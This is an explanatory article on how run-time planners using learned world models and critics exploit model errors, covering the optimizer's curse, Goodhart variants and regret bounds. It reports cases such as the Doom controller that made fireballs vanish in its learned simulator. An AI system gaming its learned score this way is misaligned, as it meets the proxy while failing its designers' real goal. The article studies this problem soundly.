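# Planning against learned world models, costs and critics: how run-time search exploits their errors

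## How does an agent choose actions with a learned model and a learned cost?

Some artificial agents choose actions by searching through possible futures. Such an agent uses a *world model*, a learned function that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action, and a *cost*, a number that should be low when things go well. Before the agent acts, a search procedure (the *planner*) runs many candidate action sequences through the world model, computes the cost of each predicted outcome, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1950s, but they mostly wrote the equations themselves. In newer systems, neural networks learn the model, and often part of the cost, from data.

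Learned functions contain errors, so a search for the lowest predicted cost can find a plan that scores well only because the model or the cost is wrong. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure once people optimize it hard. This matters in practice because Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has made this kind of planning central to his programme for machine intelligence and presents the resulting agents as safe by design.

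Computer-vision researchers often use "world model" to mean a generator of video or 3D scenes, which they may judge by how the frames look (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic World Modeling*). Planning needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, which is the narrower meaning that Chu and colleagues put at the core of the term.

### Reacting and planning

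*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes two ways for an agent to get from an observation to an action. In the reactive one, Mode 1, an encoder network turns the observation $x$ into a *latent state*, a vector $s[0] = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$ that holds the information relevant to the task, and a policy network maps that vector directly to an action, $a[0] = A(s[0])$. The agent uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose, so any foresight in its behaviour comes from training.

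Mode 2 is a longer loop in which the agent plans before it acts. The encoder computes the current latent state, and the actor, the module that produces actions, proposes a sequence of them. The world model predicts the states that would follow, each prediction feeding the next, and the cost module adds up the cost of those states. The actor revises the sequence to reduce the total, and these steps repeat until the total is low. The agent then executes part of the sequence, usually the first action or the first few, and starts again from a fresh observation. LeCun's example is a car entering a bend. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that too much speed ends in a skid, while a human driver with a feel for physics predicts the skid and slows down. A world model would let the machine do the same.

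But searching is slow. LeCun calls Mode 2 "onerous" because it runs the world model many times and occupies the agent's only model with one task. He proposes training the policy to reproduce the action sequences that the planner finds. The policy can then act alone or give the planner a good sequence to start from. It will presumably also reproduce the mistakes in those plans.

### The modules of LeCun's proposal

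LeCun's 2022 position paper proposes a design rather than describing a working system. All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can use calculus to trace a change in the final cost back through them to the actions.

Perception is the encoder. It estimates the current state of the world and should keep only what the task needs.

The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future latent states under the proposed actions. LeCun wants it to predict in latent space rather than pixel by pixel, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant to the decision. He calls a network that learns this way a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Because one action can have several outcomes, his design also adds latent variables, which are unobserved inputs that represent unknowns such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. Existing JEPA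 world models are mostly deterministic and predict a single outcome. *VJEPA* (2026) offers a probabilistic version, but only theory and toy experiments support it, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

The cost module returns one number, the sum of a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s), \qquad \mathrm{IC}(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(s) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

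$\mathrm{IC}$ is the *intrinsic cost*. Designers hard-wire it, and LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may alter it, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". For a robot, it might include terms for excessive force, a low battery, failing to stand upright, or pain in nearby humans. The function is fixed, but its input is a latent state that comes from the encoder or the world model.

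The trainable cost $\mathrm{TC}$, or *critic*, is a network that estimates how much intrinsic cost lies ahead of a given state, so the agent doesn't have to roll the world model far into the future. A memory stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost. In the simplest scheme, training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce $\|\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\|^2$, the squared gap between its estimate for a stored state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost $\delta$ steps later. The memory may hold states that the world model predicted during planning as well as states that the agent encountered, so errors in the world model can enter the critic's training data.

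The actor contains both the Mode 1 policy and the Mode 2 optimizer. The configurator sits above the other modules and prepares them for the task. It sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, which determine how much each drive counts and, in effect, what the planner optimizes.

The cost in this design is the sum of an intrinsic cost, which designers know, and a critic, which is learned in training. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call the cost known, in contrast to reinforcement learning, where an agent must act in the real world to discover what an action costs. LeCun's own paper says that the world model and the cost function are both learned, unlike in classical control. The first description fits the intrinsic cost, and the second fits the critic.

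### The planning problem as a formula

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a compact system that shows the problem in its simplest form. They trained an encoder and a predictor (the world model proper) together on recorded camera images and actions, with no rewards and no description of any task. The goal comes in as another image, for instance a picture of a T-shaped block in its target position. Write $o_0$ for the current observation, $o_g$ for the goal image and $H$ for the *horizon*, the number of steps the planner looks ahead:

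$$\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{0:H-1}} \Big[\, \|\hat z_H - z_g\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k(\hat z_{0:H},\, a_{0:H-1}) \Big]$$

The first line encodes the current state and the goal, then rolls the world model forward over $H$ actions. The second line picks the actions that minimize the latent-space distance between the predicted final state and the goal, plus any further cost terms $c_k$ weighted by $\lambda_k$.

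Maes and colleagues use the first term alone, which ignores the states along the way. A plan that knocks something over therefore scores as well as a careful one, unless the damage shows in the final state. LeCun's version adds up the cost of every predicted state. The objective can also include a penalty on large movements, or a critic applied to $\hat z_H$ that estimates the cost beyond the horizon. A longer horizon lets the planner account for later consequences, but it takes more computation, and prediction errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous prediction.

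### How the planner searches

The formula does not say how to find the minimum. Maes and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which needs no derivatives. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, with a setup that follows an earlier system called DINO-WM, it runs like this:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it.
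3. Roll each sequence through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the *elites*.
5. Reset the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those of the elites.
6. Go back to step 2, for 30 rounds in all, and return the final mean as the plan.

One plan thus takes 9,000 candidate sequences, or 45,000 predictions with a horizon of 5 model steps. The search finishes in under a second because the model is small and encodes each image as a single vector. On their three other tasks, Maes and colleagues stop after 10 rounds. They warn that CEM may settle on a suboptimal plan and that it struggles when the action space is large. The plan it returns is an average of good candidates, and the world model may never have scored that average.

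*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also samples a population of sequences, and *LeWAM* (2026) groups it with CEM for that reason. It does not cut the population down to an elite. It perturbs a current plan with random noise, computes the predicted cost $J_i$ of each perturbed sequence $a^{(i)}$, and replaces the plan with a weighted average of all of them:

$$a \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}}$$

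The weights fall exponentially with cost, and the temperature $\lambda$ controls how steeply. When $\lambda$ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to the lowest-cost sequence, and as $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches a plain average.

*Gradient-based planning* starts from a guessed action sequence, rolls the world model forward, and propagates the derivative of the predicted cost $J$ backward through all $H$ predictions to each action. It then moves every action a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $J$, $a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\partial J/\partial a$, and repeats. Mode 1 has no such derivative because its actions affect the cost through the real world, which can't be differentiated. In planning, the world model takes the real world's place. LeCun considers gradients efficient when the model and the cost are well behaved, but would switch to gradient-free search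 where the cost jumps, as it can when a gripper either touches a block or just misses it.

Whichever method finds the plan, the agent need not execute all of it. Under *model-predictive control* (MPC), it executes only the first $K$ of the $H$ planned steps, observes the result, and plans again. Maes and colleagues recommend MPC because each new observation removes the prediction error that has built up. In their experiments, though, the agent executes the whole plan before replanning. A plan has 5 model steps of 5 actions each, or 25 actions. On three of the four tasks the agent may take 50 actions in all, so it can replan only once.

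### Planning as energy minimization

LeCun calls the cost an *energy*, a term from energy-based models. An energy-based model is a function $F(x, y)$ that gives every pair a number, low when $x$ and $y$ go together and high when they do not. For example, Dawid and LeCun describe snow and slow driving as a low-energy pair. To use the model, we fix $x$ and search for the $y$ with the lowest energy, $\check y = \arg\min_y F(x, y)$. Planning is the same search when $x$ is the current state plus the goal, $y$ is the action sequence, and $F$ is the predicted cost.

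Unlike probabilities, energies need not sum to one over every possible future. This is their main attraction, because nobody can compute that sum for something like video. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that it is hard to infer uncertainty from an energy. They also note that energies come in arbitrary units, so it is not straightforward to combine two from separate training runs, which is awkward for a planner that adds up several cost terms.

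Training must give pairs in the data lower energy than pairs outside it. Dawid and LeCun note that the data alone do not determine the energy function, because many functions fit the same points but differ elsewhere. Contrastive methods raise the energy only at chosen counterexamples, and LeCun warns that the number needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space. He prefers methods that limit the total volume of low-energy space.

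The extreme failure is *collapse*, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector. Prediction is then trivially perfect, and every plan is at distance zero from the goal. Maes and colleagues guard against this with a second training term that pushes the latent vectors toward a spread-out Gaussian distribution.

### Systems that plan this way

DINO-WM, by Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues (2025), trains only a predictor on top of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that it keeps frozen. V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of Meta's 2025 video model V-JEPA 2, also uses a pretrained encoder. JEPA-WM, by Basile Terver and colleagues (2026), likewise combines a pretrained encoder with an action-conditioned predictor. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and learns both the encoder and the predictor from raw pixels in a few hours on one graphics processor. In tests by Maes and colleagues,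 it beat DINO-WM on Push-T and on Reacher, a two-joint arm, fell slightly behind on a cube-moving task, and lost on the simplest task, Two-Room, where a dot must pass through a door.

These are small tasks with short horizons, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of earlier planners of this type as "promising yet still limited". Some newer designs combine the two modes. *LeWAM* trains one network that can either output actions directly or propose a set of them and use its own latent dynamics to choose among them.

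AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) is the Paris company that LeCun founded to develop world models after leaving Meta, and it had no product or research results when it announced $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans publicly, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

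### Where errors can enter

The planner minimizes the *predicted cost*, the number the model forecasts for a plan. The user cares about the *true cost*, which is measurable only after the agent executes the plan. Three learned parts can make the two costs differ.

The learned dynamics may be wrong, meaning the predictor forecasts a state that the actions do not produce. For Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained on 20,000 episodes of expert behaviour, but CEM begins with random action sequences, which the predictor must score even though they probably look little like an expert's pushes.

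A planner's estimate of the distance to the goal may be wrong even when the model predicts the future state correctly. LeWorldModel's training rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state, but it doesn't train latent distance to measure progress on a task. The latent vector also barely encodes some physical facts. Maes and colleagues had little success recovering the cube's orientation from the latent states of LeWorldModel or the two rival models they tested, so a planner that compares these states can hardly tell a correctly turned cube from a badly turned one. In Two-Room, by contrast, LeWorldModel's latent states encoded the dot's position about as well as those of its closest rival, yet planning went worse. Maes and colleagues suspect the dynamics or the planning procedure.

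In designs that have a critic, the critic's estimates of what happens beyond the planning horizon may be wrong. The agent never simulates that part of the future, so the rollout provides no check on those errors.

Training and planning both involve optimization, but at different times and over different variables. Training LeWorldModel adjusts the network's weights to minimize $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$, the error of the next prediction, plus the term against collapse. It uses a fixed set of recordings and then stops. Planning keeps the weights frozen and searches for actions that minimize $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, repeating the search at every decision. Agents in the Dreamer family, which also learn world models, do all their optimization beforehand. They train a policy using the world model as a simulator, and at run time the policy acts without it. Training can build the model's errors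 into the policy too, but a single set of policy weights has to serve every training state at once, while a planner fits a new action sequence to the current state, which may be unlike any in the recordings.

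## Why does a harder search pick out the errors of a learned cost?

A planner ranks plans by numbers that contain errors, and the plan that comes out on top tends to be one whose error is flattering. To see why, call the negative of a plan's cost its *score*, so that higher is better, and write

$$U = V + X$$

where $U$ is the predicted score, $V$ the true score, and $X$ the error, whether it comes from the dynamics, the distance to the goal or the critic. The planner scores $N$ candidates and takes the one with the highest $U$. A candidate can reach a high $U$ through a high $V$, a high $X$ or some of each, and the planner has access only to the sum. So the winner usually has an above-average $V$ and an above-average $X$. Errors that average zero over all the candidates don't average zero over the winners, and each extra candidate is another chance to draw a large $X$.

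Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who ranks options by estimated value and picks the top one. Such a person should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every single estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

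$$U_{i^*} - V_{i^*} \;\ge\; U_{i^*} - V_{i'} \;\ge\; U_{i'} - V_{i'}$$

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds $V_{i'}$, and the right one because no estimate exceeds $U_{i^*}$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression is zero on average, so the first expression, the disappointment, is at least zero on average. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

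The average disappointment grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler calculate that it is 0.85 with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten, when the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. It is smaller when the options really differ. If the true values of three options lie one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (the original article had 0.22). Shared errors also reduce it, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change the ranking. This probably helps planners somewhat. Similar action sequences go through the same network, so their errors should overlap, and the 9,000 candidates behind one LeWorldModel plan on Push-T should have the effect of far fewer than 9,000 independent draws.

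### Noisy scores: the agent is disappointed but still gains

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables. Half of the variance in the predicted score then comes from the true score and half from noise, so a plan with predicted score $u$ has an expected true score of $u/2$. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal averages about 2.51. Predicted scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the highest of 100 averages $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$, and the plan with that score has an expected true score of half that, about 1.77.

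The agent gets half of what it was promised. But a plan picked at random has an expected true score of 0, so the search was well worth doing, and a bigger search does better still. For error and true-score variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$, the expected true score of the winner is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}}\; m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Larger errors slow the gain down, but $m_N$ always grows with $N$, so more search never hurts here.

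Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which in this example means halving every predicted score. This removes the disappointment, but the agent still picks the same plan because halving all the scores preserves their order. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others, which is the idea behind the uncertainty penalties covered in a later section.

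### Rare mistakes: more search does harm

Now suppose that the model scores 99% of candidates exactly right, with true scores from a standard normal. The other 1% are mistakes, for which the model predicts a score of 5 while the true score is -2. An ordinary candidate practically never reaches 5, so if the search turns up even one mistake, the planner chooses it. With $N$ candidates, the chance of that is $1 - 0.99^N$, and the expected true score of the winner is

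$$0.99^N\, m_N \;-\; 2\,(1 - 0.99^N)$$

| Candidates | Noisy scores: predicted | Noisy scores: true | Rare mistakes: chance of including one | Rare mistakes: predicted | Rare mistakes: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.05 | -0.02 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 10% | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 15 | 2.45 | 1.23 | 14% | 2.19 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | 4.09 | -0.35 |
| 300 | 4.07 | 2.03 | 95% | 4.90 | -1.76 |

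Up to about 15 candidates, extra search mostly finds better ordinary plans. Beyond that, the best ordinary plan improves very slowly while the chance of a mistake keeps climbing, and past roughly 80 candidates the agent does worse than it would by picking a plan at random. The predicted score rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from that score alone.

The two cases differ in the average true score of the plans that share a given predicted score, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$. As long as this average rises with $u$, a harder search helps. With noisy scores, it is $u/2$, which always rises. With rare mistakes, it equals $u$ for ordinary plans and then drops to -2 at $u = 5$. Search does harm once it reaches high predicted scores that come mainly from errors on bad plans. The average size of the errors matters less. In the noisy example every plan's predicted score is wrong, by 0.8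 on average, whereas the average error in the rare-mistake example is only 0.07.

The cross-entropy method is more complicated than one round of independent draws because it refits its sampling distribution to the elites after each round. With 300 candidates and a 1% error rate, the first round contains about three mistakes, all among the 30 elites. If they lie close together in action space, the refitted distribution may drift toward them and produce more in the next round, but if they are scattered, averaging over the elites may cancel their effect. Which of these happens in trained planners has to be measured, and the next section describes how success rises and falls during a real search.

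### Which kinds of Goodhart's law apply to a planner?

Goodhart's law comes from an observation Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable for any inexact measure. It affects every planner with a learned cost, and it is the only form of Goodhart's law in the noisy-score example.

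*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simplified model may fit well where the data lie and fail elsewhere, as when a low-degree polynomial leaves out terms that are tiny in the observed range and large outside it. The world itself may also follow different rules in the new region. A learned cost can fail like the wind gauge in their example, which reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers planned for, so its readings stop tracking the damage. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule handles it. The extremal kind is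 harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

This variant should worry planner designers most. The random pushes that CEM tries on Push-T probably lie in such a region, and the rare-mistake example roughly illustrates what can happen there.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when the optimizer intervenes on a variable that was only correlated with the goal. This can happen to a planner because it chooses its own actions, while its training data record the actions of some other policy. Suppose a car's world model learns from recordings in which drivers ran the wipers whenever it rained. If the camera misses the rain and the cost favours a dry road, the planner can lower its predicted cost by switching the wipers off, even though the road stays wet. Training on recordings with randomly chosen actions instead of expert demonstrations avoids this problem.

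*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned reward models for language, uses the term only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. A world model has no goals, so this variant does not apply to a lone planner, even though researchers call plans that exploit the model's errors "adversarial". It could apply on a public road, where other drivers might take advantage of a car they know will always yield.

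### Heavy-tailed errors

In the noisy-score example, more search kept finding better plans because large errors were as rare as large true scores. This no longer holds if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For example, if errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, one draw in 100 has an error above 10, whereas a standard normal true score almost never exceeds 10. A predicted score above 10 is then almost certainly due to the error alone, and the plan's true score is that of an ordinary plan.

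Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. They model stronger optimization as a rising threshold $t$ on the predicted score and ask what happens to the average true score of the plans that pass it. Under three conditions, the answer is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid X + V \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

An agent may gain from moderate search, but in the limit of ever harder search it can end up no better off than if it had not searched at all. This outcome is called *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result assumes that the error is independent of the true score and that it is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail, under which a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one of them. It also assumes that the tail of the true score is lighter than the tail of the error by a sufficient margin.

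A companion theorem covers errors with light tails. If the error is independent of the true score, its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true score has no upper limit, then the average true score grows without bound as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar split between light and heavy tails in the same additive model. Normal errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law, while power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's can make the correlation between proxy and goal negative among the top-scoring cases.

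Kwa and colleagues also show that keeping the optimized policy close to a trusted starting policy by penalizing the KL divergence between them need not help when scores are heavy-tailed. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A policy can shift a tiny amount of probability onto outputs with enormous scores, which raises its average score to any level while the divergence stays near zero. This result does not depend on an independence assumption.

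The reassuring theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true score, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is its weak point. In their counterexample, the true score follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true score lies between -1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed, yet an extreme search selects only cases from this middle range, because the error can push the predicted score very high only there. They give the limit of the average true score as 0. Working it through gives 1, but in either case the average stops growing. The rare-mistake example breaks independence more severely, since the error is 7 on bad plans and 0 on all others. As a result, the true score there falls below the no-search level, which independent heavy-tailed errors cannot cause in the limit.

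How much of this carries over to planning depends on the cost. LeWorldModel's cost is a squared distance, which can't go below zero, so error can lower a plan's predicted cost by at most the plan's true cost. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and a distance to a goal image has the bound that matters, since the planner minimizes it. A plan that ends far from the goal can still have a predicted distance near zero, and a single plan like that is enough to mislead the search. A critic usually has no such bound unless its designers build one in.

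### Why a low average error is not enough

World models report their quality as an average prediction error over held-out recordings. What matters to the user is *regret*, the true cost of the chosen plan minus the true cost of the best available plan. Write $J(a)$ for the true cost of a plan $a$, $\hat J(a)$ for its predicted cost, $\hat a$ for the planner's choice and $a^*$ for the best plan. Then

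$$J(\hat a) - J(a^*) = \big[J(\hat a) - \hat J(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat a) - \hat J(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(a^*) - J(a^*)\big]$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $\hat a$ has the lowest predicted cost. What remains is how much the model underestimates the cost of the chosen plan, plus how much it overestimates the cost of the best one. Each is at most the largest error on any plan in the search, so

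$$J(\hat a) - J(a^*) \;\le\; 2 \max_a \big|\hat J(a) - J(a)\big|$$

The guarantee holds only if the maximum covers every plan the planner can reach. *World Action Planner* (2026), which describes a robot planner that ranks imagined candidates, derives a bound of the same form, with twice a world-model error term plus a term for ranking mistakes.

The average error does not bound the regret as the maximum error does. In the rare-mistake example, the average error over candidates is 0.07. With 300 candidates, the planner picks a mistake 95% of the time, so the average error on the plans it picks is about 6.7, or 95 times as large. A perfect scorer would find a plan worth 2.9, but the planner gets -1.76, so the regret is about 4.6. A larger search can still find rarer mistakes. If one plan in 10,000 is a mistake, the average error drops to 0.0007, but a search over 9,000 independent candidates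 finds one 59% of the time.

An average error over the recordings becomes informative about regret once we multiply it by how much more often the planner chooses a plan than the recordings contain it, which here is a factor of 95. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) derives a regret bound of this kind, with a term that combines the model's average error on the training distribution with how far the planner departs from the policy that produced the data. The bound gets worse as the search moves away from the recordings, however accurate the model is on them.

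*Search or Scoring?* (2026) considers errors that are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If we pick the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of $N$, its regret is then at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. This limit grows slowly with $N$, from $6.8\sigma$ for 300 candidates to only $8.5\sigma$ for 9,000. However, the paper also notes that real planners violate the assumptions behind it. Their errors depend on the action and don't average zero, $\sigma$ grows with distance from the training data, and CEM chooses its later candidates using the same predictions that contain the errors.

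Small experiments support the distinction between prediction error and regret. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) drew 300 random action sequences for each of a set of start and goal states, rolled them out for five steps, and compared the sequence the model ranked highest with the one that did best in the simulator. Models with similar one-step prediction errors had substantially different regret. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to the one dimension of a model's state that determines which of two goals is active. In 240 episodes, the agent succeeded 197 times, walked into a hazard 35 times and ran out of time 8 times, and the total prediction error reflected none of this variation. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the failures came from the error in the goal dimension rather than from a hard search.

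Even perfect prediction would not remove all the regret. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) executes 128 candidates from the last round of a CEM search and splits the regret into two parts. The selection part is the difference in task error between the candidate chosen using the model's predictions and the one that would be chosen by applying the same latent distance to the true futures. The objective part is the difference in task error between that second candidate and the physically best one. A better world model can reduce only the selection part, which can be negative when a wrong prediction happens to lead to a better plan.

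### A regret bound for JEPA planners

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct test of this reasoning on LeCun's type of model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, study a planner that minimizes latent distance to a goal, and define regret as the loss in the probability of reaching the goal observation. For a plan of $T$ steps they prove

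$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\,T\,c_3 \sqrt{\max_a \mathcal{R}(a)}, \qquad c_3 = \max_{a,\,x_0,\,x_g} \sqrt{\frac{w(x_g \mid a)}{w(x_0)}}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(a)$ is the model's training risk for action $a$, averaged over states, $w(x_0)$ is the probability of a starting state in the data, and $w(x_g \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to the goal state.

This guarantee derives low regret from low training risk, but it is consistent with the previous argument because both of its factors can be large. The maximum runs over all actions, so the model has to be accurate for every action, not just the typical one. The ratio $c_3$ grows when the data rarely contain some state, and a search is likely to find errors in such states. If a starting state is 100 times rarer than a goal state, $c_3$ is at least 10. Regret can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is then useful for a five-step plan only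 if $\sqrt{\max_a \mathcal{R}(a)}$ is below 0.01.

The training loss that engineers watch differs from $\max_a \mathcal{R}(a)$. The theory assumes that each action is tried from states drawn at random, whereas expert recordings contain only what the expert did in each state. The multi-step result also assumes a deterministic world. The analysis includes a loss term that real JEPA models lack, although Cui and colleagues found that adding it to LeWorldModel did no harm (success on Push-T went from 90.7% to 91.3%).

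A second pair of theorems replaces the ideal risk with one estimated from a finite data set, and gives a much weaker guarantee. These bounds add a constant, $c = 2 - q$. For a start state, a goal state and an action, the squared joint probability of the two states under that action is divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The largest value of this ratio over actions, averaged over pairs of states, is $q$. A joint probability never exceeds either separate probability, so $q$ is at most 1 and $c$ is at least 1. Regret is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. The finite-sample bound for multi-step planning therefore holds for every model, good or bad, and cannot certify a planner. The formula is still useful for describing a trade-off, in which a larger latent vector loses less information but needs more data.

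The experiments in the same work don't estimate $c_3$ or the worst-action risk, so they leave the bound untested. They do show that a DINO-WM planner's success rate on Push-T fell from 64.0% at a horizon of 25 to 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. This fall is consistent with the factor $T$, but it is weak evidence for it because longer tasks are harder for other reasons too.

### How errors compound over the horizon

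The factor $T$ reflects the way a world model predicts several steps ahead, by feeding each prediction into the next. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $t$ steps, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and let $L$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Then $e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon$, and starting from $e_0 = 0$,

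$$e_H \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

For large $H$, this bound grows like $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$ when $L$ is above 1, the rate that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. When $L$ is 1, the bound is $H\varepsilon$, and when $L$ is below 1, it levels off. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the bound is 0.06 after 5 steps and 0.98 after 25. With $L = 0.9$, it is 0.09 after 25 steps.

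In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured these errors on simulated and real data and found that the dynamics of the system being modelled were the strongest factor in their shape and size. Small errors matter less for a block that slides to a stop than for a gripper that either catches an edge or misses it.

A planner that scores only the final predicted state, like LeWorldModel's, is affected only by the error in that state, $e_H$. If the planner instead adds up the cost of every predicted state, as LeCun proposes, the errors in all those states add up too. If these errors grow in proportion to the number of steps, their sum grows with $H^2$. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives this quadratic growth for errors in the transition model and linear growth for errors in the learned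 reward.

Compounding and selection make each other worse. The $\varepsilon$ in these formulas has to hold along the plan the planner chooses, and the planner favours plans whose accumulated errors put the predicted end state near the goal. A longer horizon gives the search more action variables to adjust and larger errors to exploit. Model-predictive control resets $e_t$ to zero at every new observation, but it does less against selection, because each replan searches the same model. If the model wrongly predicts that pushing through a wall leads to the goal, an agent that replans every second can keep choosing to push at the wall.

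## Do planners find good plans or flaws in the world model?

An experimenter can test whether a planner has found a good plan or a flaw in the world model by executing the plan and comparing the result with the prediction. One failed plan is weak evidence that the search exploited a flaw, because an inaccurate model also misleads an agent that hardly searches. A more specific sign of exploitation is that the predicted cost keeps falling as the search continues, while the true cost stalls or rises.

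### An agent that cheated its learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained neural networks to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. One network compressed each video frame to 64 numbers. Another learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller entirely inside this learned copy of the game. The score was the number of time steps the controller survived, up to 2,100.

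In early runs, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters in the learned copy of the game from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The controller could read the copy's entire hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

The copy draws each next frame at random from a predicted distribution, and a *temperature* setting controls how random the draws are. The average scores at five temperatures were:

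| Temperature | Score in the learned copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the end in the learned copy of the game but scored slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which average 210. Raising the temperature to 1.15 made exploits harder to find, and the controller then scored well above 750 in the real game, the threshold for solving it. At 1.30, the copy was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

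The controller did not cause all of the gap at the lowest temperature, 0.1. At that setting the monsters in the copy never fire, whatever the player does, so almost any controller gets a near-perfect score and none learns to dodge. The experiment also tested only a policy trained inside a model, so it doesn't show whether a planner that searches the model at run time would exploit its errors in the same way.

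### Gradient-based planners

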